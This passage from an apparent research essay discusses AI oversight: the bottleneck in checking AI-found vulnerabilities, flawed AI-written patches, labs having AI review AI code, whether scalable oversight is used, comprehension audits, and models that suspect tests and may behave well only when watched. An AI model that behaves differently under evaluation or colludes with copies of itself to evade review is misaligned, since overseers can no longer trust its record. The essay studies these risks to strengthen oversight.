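The time that checking takes probably explains most of the drop from 37,966 findings to 7,349. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000, and described human validation as the bottleneck. If each of the remaining 23,000 took two hours, one person working full time would need about 25 years. An AI can produce reports much faster than people can check them, although Christiano may well be right that checking one report is easy.

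The small number of fixes is harder to explain. Of the 5,083 flaws that Anthropic had reported and neither withdrawn nor marked as duplicates, the ledger counts only 4% as fixed. Part of the reason is that maintainers have to write a fix, make sure it breaks nothing else and release it, but they also have to check the report again. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck contrasts such rejections with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are correct. The two figures don't necessarily contradict each other, because they cover different sets of reports and a real bug may not be a security problem.

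The true number of fixes is also higher than the ledger records. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own software that do not appear in the ledger. Even with a complete count, the ledger would not show how long maintainers spent on checking and how long on repair.

If AI also writes the repairs, those need checking too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. Both models had a low rate of complete fixes. Some patches closed only one of several routes to an attack, and others passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better, but somebody still has to establish that a repair blocks every attack,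 and this is much harder than confirming that one attack works.

### AI reviewers inside the laboratories

AI companies have the same problem with their own code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. It defines leading a task as completing most of it while a person supervises, corrects the AI's course and approves the result. The person can approve the result without understanding it.

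Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, has published a description of the stages of AI adoption in companies and places Anthropic at the third. At this stage, the main safeguards are automatic reviews and limits on what agents receive as input, and people step in only for exceptions. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who writes under the name roon, described having no choice but to ask a second copy of the company's model Astra to read the first copy's output, and thought that people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier. These are individuals' remarks rather than measurements, but they agree with the companies' figures.

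A second copy of a model can catch careless mistakes, but it is much less likely to catch errors the two share, and it is a poor safeguard against bad aims because both copies have the same aims. The companies also run tests and watch how the software behaves. These checks work best for faults that soon become visible.

AI companies also use AI graders to train their models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how versions of GPT-4 classified answers according to a human-written rubric and contributed to the reward during training. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model compared pairs of answers using a written list of principles, and its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness. People wrote the standards in both cases, much as they would write the second-level rule in Barstad's scheme, but the graders were large models that could misapply those standards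 without anyone noticing.

### Whether anyone uses scalable oversight

Bodkin and colleagues state that there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Whether AI graders contradict this depends on what counts as such a protocol. OpenAI and Anthropic have documented several protocols if the term covers any method in which AI supervises AI. The graders don't count if the term covers only methods such as debate, which are supposed to help people discover when the AI supervisor is wrong, because nothing in the grading method exposes the graders' mistakes.

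CriticGPT, the critic that reviews computer code, comes closer to being a counterexample. When OpenAI announced it in 2024, the company said it was beginning to integrate similar critics into its process for rating outputs, which would be scalable oversight in a fairly ordinary sense. But the announcement does not show how widely OpenAI used the critics or whether they improved the finished models. The claim by Bodkin and colleagues therefore seems right for debate and similar protocols, but too strong for AI assistance in general. Companies may also use methods they have not published.

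Bodkin and colleagues propose to test people's understanding instead. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose an important piece of research or code, and the people responsible for it have to explain it without AI help. They need a thorough understanding of its design and behaviour and a good grasp of its main findings. If they fail, they must pause the work and any release that depends on it until they understand it well enough. If they fail repeatedly, their unit would lose its permission to release anything.

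Such audits would avoid the circularity objection by ruling out reliance on AI work that no person understands. This is nearly the opposite of Barstad's approach, in which people may rely on an argument network that none of them has read. Barstad's developers might still pass an audit of the score function, which should be short, and of the restrictions, which people wrote. The predictors are where bias is easiest to hide, but auditors would demand the least explanation of them, because they would not expect anyone to explain a model's internal workings beyond what the industry already understands.

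Some evidence suggests that understanding is declining. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code, with fewer human review comments per line and far fewer on code from automated accounts. He and colleagues found a rise in comments, but they counted comments per change, and a change can contain any number of lines, so both findings can be true. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which AI help left developers worse at understanding, reading and debugging code that used an unfamiliar software library.

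Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI generally has this effect. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, and those who rarely do the work themselves lose the skill to judge it. Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation, so the size of the effect for AI agents is uncertain. If it is large, Barstad's predictors would have to account for changes in people's reliability. A function that had learned which programmers were reliable in 2024 might give their judgements too much weight after an AI had written their code for two years.

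### Models that suspect a test

A record of an AI's behaviour is reliable only if the AI behaves the same way when nobody is checking. A model that can tell when it may be in a test could behave well there and badly elsewhere.

A model that suspects a test may not have concluded that it is in one, and it may behave well for good reasons. But people can learn much less from its good behaviour if it suspects tests often. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. If it had no idea that they were tests, people could be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than 0.3% of similar cases. If it considered the possibility in 960 of them, only the other 40 show how it behaves when the thought hasn't come up, and 40 good results can't rule out a misbehaviour rate of 7%. Even these 40 may be misleading, because a model can suspect a test without saying so.

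It also matters how often the model suspects it is being tested in ordinary use. If it does so as often as during testing, it can't easily save its bad behaviour for when it isn't being watched, and the suspicion might even help to keep it behaving well. If it suspects a test in only 5% of ordinary cases, it can tell tests from ordinary use fairly well. The rate of suspicion during testing isn't enough to show which is the case.

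In Barstad's scheme, this matters much less for the score functions than for the AIs around them. A short program that receives only a few numbers about each step can't suspect anything, but a predictor large enough to forecast human judgement might, as might an AI whose job is to report contradictions. Barstad's Bayes-games, in which AIs bet on how people will answer, also work best if the AIs can't tell which bets anyone will settle.

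For many steps, people could have the predictor commit to forecasts for, say, 10,000 of them, then pick 100 at random and put those to real reviewers. Because nobody would have chosen the 100 beforehand, the predictor could not identify them, however suspicious it was. But this works only for steps that people are willing to show to a reviewer, which excludes those that Barstad would withhold as possibly manipulative. A predictor may be able to recognise those steps.
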